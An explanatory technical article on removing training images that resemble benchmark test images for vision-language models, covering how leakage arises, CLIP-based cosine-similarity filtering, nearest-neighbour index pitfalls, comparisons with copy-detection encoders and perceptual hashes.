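# Removing training images that resemble benchmark test images, using CLIP embedding similarity

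## How test images end up in training data

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, if it is shown a photograph of a road and asked for the speed limit, it should give the number on the sign. Developers train these models on millions of images from the web and from public datasets, then compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with questions and known answers. Some images appear in both the training data and the benchmarks. Test-set leakage occurs when a model's training data contains items from a benchmark on which the model is later tested. Decontamination means searching the training data for such items and removing the ones found. For images, a common method uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that can turn a picture into a list of numbers. Developers then discard training pictures whose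 numbers are too close to those of a test picture.

### What a held-out test set is for

Benchmark builders hold back a sample of images, the test set, and use a model's score on it to estimate how the model will do on images it has never seen. The estimate is good only if the test images are just as new to the model. A large network can memorise the answer to a particular picture, and a memorised answer looks the same as one the network worked out. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that, at worst, a complete copy of a benchmark could slip into the training data, and the score would then carry no information about generalisation.

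In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on a benchmark to distinguish memorization from ability. After three passes through MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require the image, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 62.0% to 99.0%. They then altered each question by picking a different answer option at random, having a language model describe a version of the picture in which that option would be correct, and having an image generator redraw the picture to match while keeping its layout. (In an example from another benchmark, the 35 on a speed-limit sign becomes a 45.) They discarded every redrawn picture that did not clearly support its new answer. The original model scored 78.2% on the altered questions, so these were no harder than the old ones. The model trained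 on MMStar scored 56.0%, so it had become worse at the task despite its higher benchmark score.

That is very heavy exposure, since the model saw every test item, with its answer, three times. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to accidental leakage. They mixed 1,340 test questions from the science benchmark ScienceQA into the ordinary fine-tuning data of a model from LLaVA, a widely copied family of open vision-language models, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 70%. A stray photograph among hundreds of millions, with no question attached, is a still weaker exposure, and neither experiment measures how much it would change a score.

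### The web crawl

Test images can end up in training data by accident, through the ordinary way of building a web-scale dataset. Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web, publishes a snapshot of it roughly every month. *LAION-400M* (2021), a public set of about 400 million captioned images, searched those snapshots for image tags with alt-text, the short description that a web page supplies for a picture, and downloaded each image from its address. It then removed items with tiny files or very short texts, repeats of the same address and text, illegal content, and images that did not match their text, but none of these checks compares an image with a benchmark.

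Researchers publish benchmarks on the same web that training images are crawled from, and the pictures spread from there. A crawler can also collect a test image without finding the benchmark, by finding the photographer's own upload or someone's repost of it. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that is probably the most reused image set in the field, came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) also lists Flickr as the source of Flickr30k, Open Images, and the validation and test images of ImageNet.

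The benchmarks with no overlap fit this account. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs collected from the internet, and searched those pairs for images from 35 evaluation datasets. Nine datasets showed no overlap. Most were synthetic or specialised, like the handwritten digits of MNIST, which few people post as ordinary pictures; others contained images newer than the training data. Smaller web-sourced collections also show overlap, though the one audit, in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026), confirmed only 15 shared images among 25,417.

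### Datasets built from the same pictures

The other route is through the curated public datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Dataset builders often write new questions for existing pictures. The survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) lists COCO as the source of the images in RefCOCO (find the object that a phrase describes), VQA (answer a question about a photograph) and LVIS (detect objects from a large vocabulary). Images can also pass through several datasets. *Zooming from Context to Cue* (2025) checked its benchmarks against its training images and found COCO pictures in MMBench and IconQA. It also found that another benchmark, MIBench, included a dataset whose COCO pictures came from Visual Genome. Because the names and questions differ, a team can train on one of these datasets and test on another without noticing that they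 share images.

Training and test images can overlap even within one dataset if its splits change between releases. Ramos and colleagues note that COCO's 2017 training split includes its 2014 validation images, so a model trained on the newer release has been trained on images held out for testing in the older one.

Charts and diagrams end up in training data the same way. *LMMs-Eval* (2024), a project that standardises the testing of these models, compared LLaVA's training data with more than twenty benchmarks. The overlap exceeded 20% for four of them, including the chart benchmark ChartQA, and LLaVA's data contained the training splits of all four. The comparison also found identical images, including some from ChartQA and the benchmark MM-Vet. Combining datasets makes this overlap harder to track. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 public datasets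 into one training corpus. It found three variants of AI2D, a set of textbook-style science diagrams, in circulation online and merged them into one. When the data company DatologyAI decontaminated its training corpus for *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the items it removed mainly matched benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets. Very few matched benchmarks with visually distinct images.

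Benchmarks still reuse existing images. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, built a new benchmark of 2,860 questions on COCO and Visual Genome images, and reports that nobody checked whether those images were in the tested models' training data. Visual Genome has no held-out split, so developers have not agreed to keep any part of it out of training.

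*Zooming from Context to Cue* defends the overlap between its training and test images on two grounds: the main rival method had also trained on COCO images, so the comparison was even, and the new model had never seen questions about several images at once, so it could not have memorised the answers. The first argument supports the ranking of two models that saw roughly the same pictures, but not their absolute scores or a comparison with a third model trained on something else. The second depends on whether seeing a picture without its test question helps a model, which has to be measured.

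### Three distinctions

"Leakage" covers rather different situations, and Ramos and colleagues sort them along three lines.

- What leaked: the image only, or the image with its annotation. OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, trained on LAION's web images. It has met some of ImageNet's validation photographs, but with whatever text stood beside them on the web and without ImageNet's labels, so this is image-only leakage. An ordinary classifier that trains on ImageNet's training split meets copies of some validation photographs together with a class label. Ramos and colleagues call that full leakage (although the label on the copy is often a different one).
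- Where it leaked from: within one dataset, or between datasets. ImageNet's training and validation splits share images, which careful design should have ruled out. COCO's test images, on the other hand, appear in the training split of Open Images, a separate project that also drew on Flickr.
- How close the copy is. Hard leakage means identical images. Soft leakage means nearly identical ones, for instance two shots of the same person in slightly different poses.

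Any combination can occur, so there are eight kinds of leakage. An image filter measures only how close the copy is. Whoever runs it already knows which datasets the training data includes. The filter doesn't use the annotations, so it can't distinguish image-only leakage from full leakage. This distinction matters because people disagree about whether image-only leakage is harmful. DatologyAI, for example, counts a test image with a different question attached as legitimate training data.

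### Why word matching does not carry over

Developers of text-only models have a fairly simple way to decontaminate training data. They look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that a training document shares with a test question, with n typically between 8 and 13. This works because a copied sentence keeps its words. With a photograph, however, saving it at a lower quality, shrinking it, or trimming a few rows from the top changes or moves most of the numbers in the file, even though a person still sees the same photograph. A search for identical runs of pixels would miss all of these copies. Using shorter runs would not solve the problem, because any two pictures with a patch of plain white background would match.

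Matching only the words of the question does not help much either. DatologyAI gives the example "What is the title of this chart?", which accompanies thousands of unrelated charts.

*LMMs-Eval* adapts n-gram matching to images. A pretrained network first converts each image into a sequence of 32 discrete codes, and the search then looks for shared runs of eight codes, which corresponds to about a quarter of the image. N-gram matching can work on images only after a neural network replaces the pixels with a representation that survives copying. More commonly, the network produces an embedding instead.

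### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers whose length is the same whatever the size of the input. An image's vector is called its embedding. In the version of CLIP that Ramos and colleagues used, an embedding has 512 numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but the direction of the whole vector is useful because the encoder is trained to give related inputs similar directions.

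Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. For embeddings a and b, it is their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, have a similarity of exactly 1.

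CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length so that an image can be compared directly with a sentence. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on their 400 million image-caption pairs. Each training step took a batch of N images and their N captions, and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion false pairs per batch. The vector for an image of a dog on a beach therefore ends up near the vectors for sentences about dogs on beaches, and far from those for unrelated sentences.

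"CLIP score" usually means the similarity between an image and its caption. LAION-400M's builders used it to check whether pictures fitted their alt-text, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. Later datasets used cut-offs between roughly 0.24 and 0.28, depending on the dataset and the version of CLIP, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). A leakage filter can run on the same network, but it compares images with other images, without using the text encoder, and removes those that score high instead of keeping them. The cut-offs for the two filters are not interchangeable. Ramos and colleagues count two images as a match only at 0.95 or above, far higher than the caption cut-offs.

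CLIP is a slightly odd tool for this, because its training never compares two images. Two photographs get similar embeddings because similar captions would suit them. Copies of one photograph are the extreme case, but two different photographs of dogs on beaches also get somewhat similar embeddings.

The filter computes a CLIP embedding for every training image and every test image. It then removes each training item whose image has a cosine similarity to any test image at or above a chosen threshold, τ.

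## Computing the similarity between training and test images

The filter reduces each training item to one number, the highest cosine similarity between any of its images and any test image. If x is a training item (one or more images with their text), E is the set of all test images and f is the encoder, that number is

s(x) = max cos(f(i), f(e)), over every image i in x and every test image e in E

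The filter flags x when s(x) ≥ τ. The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for each test image e:
    t[e] = encode(preprocess(e))
    t[e] = t[e] / length(t[e])

for each training item x:
    s = -1
    for each image i in x:
        v = encode(preprocess(i))
        v = v / length(v)
        for each test image e:
            s = max(s, dot(v, t[e]))
    if s >= τ:
        flag x
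```

The same code works with any image encoder. The simplest filters delete every image they flag, while others also compare the text before deleting anything.

### From an image file to a vector of length 1

An encoder accepts images of one fixed size, which is 224 × 224 pixels for ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Ramos and colleagues used. CLIP's official code resizes each picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square. This removes about 44% of the area of a widescreen (16:9) picture, and the removed parts don't affect the embedding.

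The code then rescales each colour value by dividing it by 255, subtracting a fixed mean (0.481 for red) and dividing by a fixed standard deviation (0.269 for red). These steps and constants appear in EIDORA's *CLIP VITB32*, the documentation of a repackaged copy of the network. For example, a red value of 255 becomes (1 − 0.481)/0.269, or about 1.93. The network turns the grid of rescaled values into the embedding.

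The last step before any comparison is to divide each vector by its own length. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is simply their dot product, so the program doesn't have to divide again for every pair. Scaling also makes cosine similarity interchangeable with ordinary straight-line distance, because for vectors of length 1

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32, and 0.98 to a distance of 0.2. Converting between the two is useful because much search software works with distances. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists the conversions for Faiss, a widely used open-source library for searching large collections of vectors.

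### A worked example

Vectors of three numbers are enough to follow the calculation. Suppose there is one test image, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its length is already 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. There are three training images:

| Training vector | Length | Dot product with test vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0.5) | 5.025 | 5.0 | 0.995 |
| (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
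| (1, 0, 2) | 2.236 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The filter flags (3, 4, 0.5) and (4, 3, 0) at τ = 0.95, but only (3, 4, 0.5) at τ = 0.98. The dot products in the third column would not work as similarity scores on their own, because they grow with the length of the training vector and have no fixed maximum on which to base a threshold.

A second test image with the embedding (0, 0, 1) has similarities of about 0.10, 0 and 0.89 to the three training images. Adding it to the check raises the highest similarity of (1, 0, 2) from 0.27 to 0.89, still below both thresholds, and leaves those of the other two training images unchanged. A new test image can raise a training image's highest similarity but never lower it, so a developer who adds benchmarks and keeps the same threshold will flag at least as many training images as before.

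### Training items with several images

Some training items contain more than one image. For example, Wiedmann and colleagues store a multi-page document as a list of page images with questions about them. DatologyAI's pipeline, described in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, gives such an item the similarity of whichever of its images is closest to the test image. If an item held both (4, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 2) from the example above, its similarity to the original test image would be 0.96.

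Averaging similarities over a document's pages would hide leaks. Suppose one page of a 20-page document is an exact copy of a test image, with a similarity of 1, and the other 19 pages have similarities of 0.5. The average is 0.525, far below any threshold in use, while the maximum is 1.

The disadvantage is that long items get more chances to be flagged by mistake. If each unrelated page had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a document with 20 such pages would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being flagged.

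### The cost for LAION-400M

Ramos and colleagues count about 407 million images in LAION-400M. Comparing all of them with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images means comparing about 2 × 10¹³ pairs. Each pair takes 512 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics card that sustains 10¹³ operations a second would finish in about 35 minutes.

Storage is more awkward. At two bytes a number, 407 million vectors of 512 numbers take up about 417 GB, more than most machines can hold in memory. The 50,000 test vectors take up only 51 MB, however. A program can therefore keep the test vectors in memory and read the training vectors from disk in batches. It multiplies each batch by the test vectors as one matrix product, keeps the largest result for each training image and throws the rest away. (Storing every similarity would take about 41 TB.)

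Producing the embeddings takes much longer than comparing them. According to its PyPI documentation, *clip-retrieval*, a tool for computing and searching CLIP embeddings, can process 100 million images with their captions in 20 hours on one RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, LAION-400M would take a little over 80 hours, and the developer would have to download all the images first. Embedding 50,000 test images would take less than a minute.

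### Reusing published embeddings

LAION's builders published the embeddings they had already computed, so anyone who downloads them only has to embed the test images. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes about 400 files of 1 GB, each holding a million vectors. This size matches 512 two-byte numbers per vector.

The comparison works only if the test images go through exactly the same steps as the training images. When Ramos and colleagues embedded their test images with CLIP's official code, the resulting vectors were not fully consistent with LAION's published ones. They fixed this by rescaling the test images the way clip-retrieval does.

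They do not say what caused the mismatch, but a likely cause is the way LAION's builders resized their images. According to Schuhmann, they resized every image to 256 × 256 pixels, with padding to avoid cropping. A 640 × 480 photograph shrinks to 256 × 192, with a blank 32-pixel bar above and below it, and CLIP receives the whole photograph with the bars. Given the original file, the official code would crop a quarter of the width from the sides and add no bars. The two inputs show the same scene at different scales and with different borders, so their embeddings differ.

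An error like this is easy to overlook because the program still runs and returns plausible similarities. Copies score lower than they should, and even a small drop can put them below the 0.98 threshold, so the filter underestimates leakage. Padding could also have the opposite effect, raising the similarity of unrelated images that have the same blank bars.

The similarities are meaningless if the training and test images were embedded with different encoders. The example configuration on clip-retrieval's PyPI page pairs LAION-400M with ViT-B/32 and the later, larger LAION-5B with another CLIP model, ViT-L/14. These two models produce vectors of different lengths, so mixing them up would at least cause an error. But OpenCLIP also has separately trained ViT-B/32 models, whose embeddings have 512 numbers like those of the original, so a program would compare the two sets without an error.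 A quick check is to embed a few hundred training images again with the local code and compare the results with the published vectors. The two embeddings of each image should have a similarity of almost exactly 1.

Published embeddings can also save developers from having to embed the benchmark images. Wiedmann and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, released their deduplication pipeline with precomputed embeddings for the images of 66 benchmark test sets. These embeddings come from SSCD, an encoder trained to recognise edited copies of an image, so a developer who uses them only has to embed the training images, but has to do so with SSCD rather than CLIP.

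### Exact search and approximate search

Exact search, or brute force, compares every training vector with every test vector. It finds every pair above the threshold, so if it misses similar images, the cause is the embeddings or the threshold. Ramos and colleagues used exact search when the training set was small enough. For larger sets, they used Faiss to build an index, a data structure that lets a program find a vector's likely neighbours without searching the whole collection.

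They also searched in the opposite direction from the pseudocode above, using each test image as a query and looking for its nearest neighbours in the training set. This works for measuring what share of a benchmark had leaked, because a single match is enough to count a test image as leaked. A filter, however, has to find all the copies. If a search returns the ten nearest neighbours and the training set contains thirty copies, at least twenty of them stay in. LAION-400M does contain repeats; Schuhmann notes that the same image with the same caption can appear at different web addresses. A range search solves this by returning every vector within a given distance of the query.

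One common kind of index in Faiss is the inverted file. It works in three steps:

1. Before any search, a clustering algorithm divides the training vectors into K groups and records the centre of each.
2. When a query arrives, the program compares it with the K centres and picks the P nearest.
3. It then compares the query only with the vectors in those P groups.

If N vectors are divided into K equally large groups and a query searches P of them, the query takes K + P × N/K comparisons. Douze and colleagues show that the total is smallest when K = √(PN). For LAION-400M with P = 16, that gives about 81,000 groups and 161,000 comparisons per query, about 2,500 times fewer than exact search. Real groups vary in size, so the formula is only approximate.

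An index is most useful for answering many separate searches quickly. Schuhmann reports that an index of LAION-400M answers a query in about 10 milliseconds. An index is less useful for a single pass over one training set with a benchmark of ordinary size, because the arithmetic of exact search takes about half an hour. It becomes more useful as the number of test images grows, or when both sets of images are huge, as when a developer searches a web crawl for duplicates of its own images.

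### How an index misses copies

An inverted file misses a copy that falls into a group the program does not search. For example, if vectors of length 1 are directions on a compass and two groups are centred at 0° and 40°, the border between the groups is at 20°. A test image at 19° belongs to the first group, and a slightly edited copy at 21° belongs to the second. Their similarity is cos 2°, or 0.999, so exact search would flag the copy at any threshold in use, but a program that searches only the nearest group never compares the two. Searching both groups would find this copy. In general, increasing P, the number of groups searched, reduces misses but slows the search.

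If the program compares the query with all the centres, this error can't affect a copy with exactly the same embedding, because the copy must fall into the same group as the query. The missed images are therefore mostly edited copies and near-duplicates.

Compression is another source of error. Large indexes usually store a short code for each vector instead of the full vector. Schuhmann describes an index of LAION-400M that takes up 6 GB, which leaves about 15 bytes for a vector that originally took 1,024. The program can then only estimate similarities, so it may score a pair at 0.93 when the true similarity is 0.96. Douze and colleagues note that a search on compressed vectors may therefore need a different threshold from an exact search. They also describe a two-stage search, in which the program uses the index to pick a generous shortlist, then recomputes those similarities from more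 accurate vectors. This removes false matches, but it can't recover copies that the first stage missed.

Ramos and colleagues got poor retrieval from a single index over all of LAION, which they attributed to the dataset's size. They instead built a separate index for each million images, about 400 indexes in total, so each test image must be searched for in all of them.

They do not explain why smaller indexes work better, but memory limits are probably part of the reason. According to its PyPI page, clip-retrieval limits an index to 4 GB by default, and indexes with more memory come closer to exact search. A 4 GB index has about 10 bytes per vector for 407 million vectors, but 4,000 bytes per vector for one million, which is enough to store all 512 numbers at full precision. Splitting the data also means that each part returns its own nearest neighbours, so a copy is ranked against fewer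 images and is more likely to appear in the results.

Developers usually judge an index by its average recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that it finds, averaged over many queries. A high average can hide queries with lower recall. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several kinds of index to an average recall of 0.99 on three datasets of about a million vectors. In searches for the 100 nearest neighbours, between 5% and 19% of the queries still had a recall below 0.99. They single out image copy detection as a task where missing one neighbour is an error.

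These figures probably overstate the danger for a leakage filter. A query counts as a failure if it misses two of its 100 nearest neighbours, even the 99th and 100th, whereas a leaked copy is normally among the very nearest. But Loh and Lee cite a report of an index that found none of the ten nearest neighbours for 4.8% of queries, despite an average recall of 0.9 on those ten.

Recall fell much further when the queries were unlike the data. In one test, Loh and Lee tuned an inverted file on LAION's image vectors and then searched it with text, and average recall on the ten nearest neighbours dropped to 0.37. Recall should be much higher for test images because they go through the same encoder as the training images, although a benchmark of charts or medical scans is still rather different from a typical web crawl. Where the index could reach the target at all, tuning on a separate sample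 of real queries removed most of the extra failures. For a leakage filter, that would mean tuning the index on benchmark images instead of training images.

A developer who uses an index can measure how much it misses by running exact search on a random sample of the test images. For 1,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet images, the arithmetic takes a fiftieth as long as for the full set, which is less than a minute at the rate assumed above. Reading the training vectors from disk adds to that time. The share of matches above τ from the exact search that the index also returned estimates what fraction of copies the index finds.

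## How the choice of encoder changes what is found

An encoder's training determines which images get similar embeddings. If a benchmark contains a photograph of a dog on a beach, a mirrored copy in the training set is leakage. The next frame from the same camera is soft leakage, in the sense that Ramos and colleagues use, and a stranger's photograph of another dog on another beach is ordinary training data. Ideally, one similarity threshold would separate the stranger's photograph from the other two, but encoders differ a lot in how close they come to this.

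### What each encoder learns to ignore

CLIP learns from captions, so its embeddings tend to leave out details that captions rarely mention, such as which way a dog is facing. This makes a mirrored copy of a test image easier to find, but it also raises the similarity score of a stranger's photograph of a similar subject.

Words inside an image strongly affect its CLIP embedding. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) tested CLIP on photographs from ten ImageNet classes with text labels pasted over them, and found that the text influenced the embeddings more than the subject of the photograph did. The embedding of a copy with a large watermark or a joke written across it could therefore be some distance from that of its original.

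DINOv2 is an image encoder that Meta trained without captions. Its training takes several crops of one image, changes their colours at random, and adjusts the network until its outputs for the crops agree. Because the network isn't trained to match captions, its embeddings keep more of an image's shapes, textures and layout than CLIP's do. A high similarity means that two images look alike, whether or not the same words describe them. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) gives this difference in training as a likely reason why DINOv2 separated real photographs from generated ones better than CLIP did.

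SSCD has a narrower purpose. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, designed it for content moderation, where a platform has to recognise new uploads of a picture it has already banned. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same original picture, so the next frame from the camera is not a copy. Each training step takes 4,096 images and makes two randomly edited versions of each. For two versions i and j of the same image, with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ, the basic loss is

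ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/T) / Σ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/T) ], with the sum over every k ≠ i

T is a constant set to 0.05. The loss is near zero when j is much closer to i than anything else in the batch. If the batch also contains the stranger's dog, the loss pushes that photograph's embedding away from i's, even though the two photographs could share a caption. The network learns to give an image nearly the same embedding with or without the edits, which include flips, crops, blur, colour changes, rotation, JPEG compression, and overlaid text and emoji.

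A second term in the loss spreads the embeddings out. For each image, it adds the negative logarithm of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different image. An image whose nearest neighbor is at a distance of 1 adds nothing, while one whose nearest neighbor is at 0.1 adds 2.3. When Pizzi and colleagues gave this term more weight in a preliminary experiment, the network became better at finding copies but worse at classifying ImageNet pictures. Copy detection works best when different pictures of dogs are far apart, which makes it harder to classify them all as dogs, so a good general-purpose encoder isn't necessarily a good copy detector.

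Yokoo (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*, trained another copy-detection model with much harsher edits, such as shuffling pixels or pasting the picture into a small part of an unrelated background. Some of the edited pictures are barely recognisable. Yokoo also corrects each embedding after training by finding its ten nearest neighbours in a collection known to contain no copies, subtracting 0.35 times their average, and rescaling the result to length 1. This removes part of what a picture shares with its lookalikes. The correction raised the share of copies found from 64% to 69%, with thresholds set so that 90% of the flagged pairs were real copies.

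### The Flickr30k comparison

Ramos and colleagues compared three encoders before choosing one for their leakage search: CLIP ViT-B/32, DINOv2 ViT-B/14, and ResNet-152, an older network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. They took 5,000 random images from Flickr30k, altered them, and searched for the originals among all 31,783 images in the dataset. There were four groups of alterations:

- Geometry: horizontal and vertical flips, and rotations by 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees.
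- Crops: 20, 50 or 100 pixels off every side. On a 500 × 375 photograph, the largest crop leaves 28% of the area.
- Pixel detail: blur, random noise, and shrinking to 128 or 256 pixels.
- Colour: greyscale, inverted colours, and red, green or blue tints.

A search succeeded if the original scored as the most similar image in the collection. All three encoders succeeded every time when the query was unaltered. CLIP did well on crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing, and it beat ResNet-152 on colour tints and loss of pixel detail. DINOv2 was the most robust to colour changes but weak on crops and geometric changes. Its weakness on crops is a little surprising because its training uses crops. Ramos and colleagues do not explain this result.

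They chose CLIP because crops and geometric changes are, in their account, the most common alterations when images pass from one dataset to another, and because LAION's published embeddings came from CLIP. The second reason would have favoured CLIP even if another encoder had done somewhat better. The comparison included no encoder trained for copy detection.

The test is also easier than filtering. Suppose an altered copy has a similarity of 0.85 to its original and 0.80 to the next closest image. The search succeeds because the original ranks first, but a filter with a threshold of 0.95 misses the copy. At that threshold, CLIP caught only 16% of the altered images in the same experiment. Every query also had an original to find, so the success rate doesn't show how often an encoder gives a high similarity to an image with no copy in the collection.

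Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, measured both abilities on 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of which look nearly the same. For the first test, Kargın compared each photograph with all the others and checked whether the closest match showed the same statue. For the second, Kargın removed every photograph of the query's statue, so that any match was false. This test used a threshold that accepted 90% of the queries whose statue was still in the collection.

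| Encoder | Right statue ranked first | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 82.9% | 67.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 38.3% |
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | 21.6% |

CLIP usually ranked the right statue first, but no more than a third of the queries without a match fell below the threshold. The photographs are separate shots of one object, so these results provide little evidence about edited copies, but they suggest that the version of CLIP in most of these filters is a poor choice for finding soft leakage. Caption training can't be the whole reason, because SigLIP 2 did much better and also learns from captions, along with some training on images alone. Even CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller squares than ViT-B/32 does, reached 87.7% on the first test.

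### Copy-detection models against CLIP

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP with a copy-detection model. They wanted to remove benchmark images from the pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs they were building from Common Crawl. Their test data came from the Image Similarity Challenge, a 2021 Facebook competition with 50,000 query images and a million reference images. Only 10,000 of the queries were copies of anything in the reference set.

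Gadre and colleagues set each encoder's threshold so that 90% of the flagged pairs were real copies. At these thresholds, Yokoo's model found 80% of the copies, and CLIP ViT-B/32 found 2%. The thresholds were about 0.60 for Yokoo's model and 0.96 for CLIP, so a similarity of 0.7 is strong evidence of copying with Yokoo's model but weak evidence with CLIP.

I would not expect a gap this wide on ordinary web data, and the authors' own follow-up gives a more realistic picture.

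The challenge includes edits that people made to evade detection, while most web copies differ in more ordinary ways. For the follow-up, Gadre and colleagues mixed about 140,000 benchmark images with 560,000 images from LAION and applied JPEG compression, flips, rotations, greyscale and changes of aspect ratio. Yokoo's model beat CLIP ViT-L/14 on almost every alteration, but not on extreme changes of aspect ratio. A CLIP threshold low enough to catch most of the copies would have removed more than twice as much data as Yokoo's model did.

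The 80% may also be too high. Yokoo reports finding at most 69% of copies at the same precision, and the last stage of the model's training used some of the challenge's own matched pairs. Including those pairs in the comparison would inflate the model's score, but it would not explain CLIP's 2%.

Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on data from the same challenge. Their measure, micro average precision, summarises how well a single threshold for all queries separates copies from other images. A perfect score is 100. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 32.2, and the best SSCD model of standard size scored 61.5. They also changed an older encoder step by step, and adding the term that spreads embeddings out raised the score the most, from 33.0 to 50.4.

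Developers have not settled on one encoder. Wiedmann and colleagues use SSCD, while DatologyAI's pipeline in *20/20 Vision Language Models* uses DINOv2 ViT-B/14. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) used SSCD to compare two Vietnamese evaluation sets with its training images, and found matches for 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC and none of the images in Crossmodal-3600. The lack of matches in Crossmodal-3600 is reassuring, because an encoder that gave high similarities to unrelated photographs would probably have matched some of those images too.

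### Images that CLIP cannot tell apart

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and part of LAION for different images with nearly the same CLIP embedding. They looked for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6, using the ViT-L/14 version of both encoders. They chose 150 of these pairs and wrote simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

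The differences fell into nine groups: orientation, the presence of a feature, the state of an object, number, position, colour, structure, text and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues then tested ten caption-trained encoders, including larger CLIP models and SigLIP, on matching pairs of images with pairs of short descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 matched 19.3% of the pairs correctly, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. Larger networks and more training data helped with colour and the state of objects, but the other seven groups remained difficult. No encoder got above 26.7% on text.

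A CLIP ViT-L/14 filter with a threshold of 0.95 would treat all 150 pairs as matches. If one image of a pair were in a benchmark and the other in the training data, the filter would flag the training image even though it is a different picture. Removing such images would waste training data. These pairs do not show whether CLIP also misses actual copies.

Tong and colleagues selected the pairs because CLIP failed on them, and they don't report how often such pairs occur among ordinary images. Ramos and colleagues, using a different version of CLIP, found almost no false matches at 0.95 in Flickr30k. The two results are compatible, because a search that compares trillions of pairs can turn up such pairs even if they are very rare.

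Rejecting any CLIP match with a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6 would exclude these pairs, but it could also leave real copies in the training set. DINOv2 is weak on geometric changes, so a rotated copy might have a high CLIP similarity and a low DINOv2 similarity, just like a pair of different images.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that describes an image's coarse appearance, and computing one doesn't require a neural network. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, describe the common version, pHash, which they used to remove duplicates from a dataset for training image generators:

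1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. Keep the 64 numbers that describe the coarsest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each number above their median and a 0 for each of the others.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Saving a photograph at lower quality or a smaller size mostly affects its fine patterns, so its hash changes by a few bits at most.

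Hashes take up much less space than CLIP embeddings. At eight bytes each, the hashes of LAION-400M's 407 million images would take up about 3.3 GB, compared with 417 GB for the embeddings. Hashes are also quick to search, because a program can find identical ones by looking them up in a table. In *mOSCAR*, Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) decontaminated a web corpus of 1.15 billion images this way, discarding every image with the same hash as an image in their benchmarks or the benchmarks' training sets. This removed an average of about 126,000 images per language for the languages with the most data.

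Allowing a few bits of an image's hash to differ catches more copies. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) computes two kinds of 64-bit hash and flags training images within five bits of a benchmark image. It removed 5,741 images, which appeared in 35,649 training samples. To avoid comparing every pair, it splits the hashes into bands. With six bands, for example, five changed bits can affect at most five of them, so at least one band must match exactly. A program can look up each band in a table and compare full hashes only for images that share a band.

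Hashes fail on alterations that move an image's coarse patterns. Aubin and colleagues found that flips, crops and colour shifts could push a copy's hash as far from the original's as the hash of an unrelated image, so no threshold separates copies from unrelated images. Hashes also falsely match images with simple compositions. Images of a shoe, a pill icon and a memory card, each centred on a white background, had hashes that differed by one bit.

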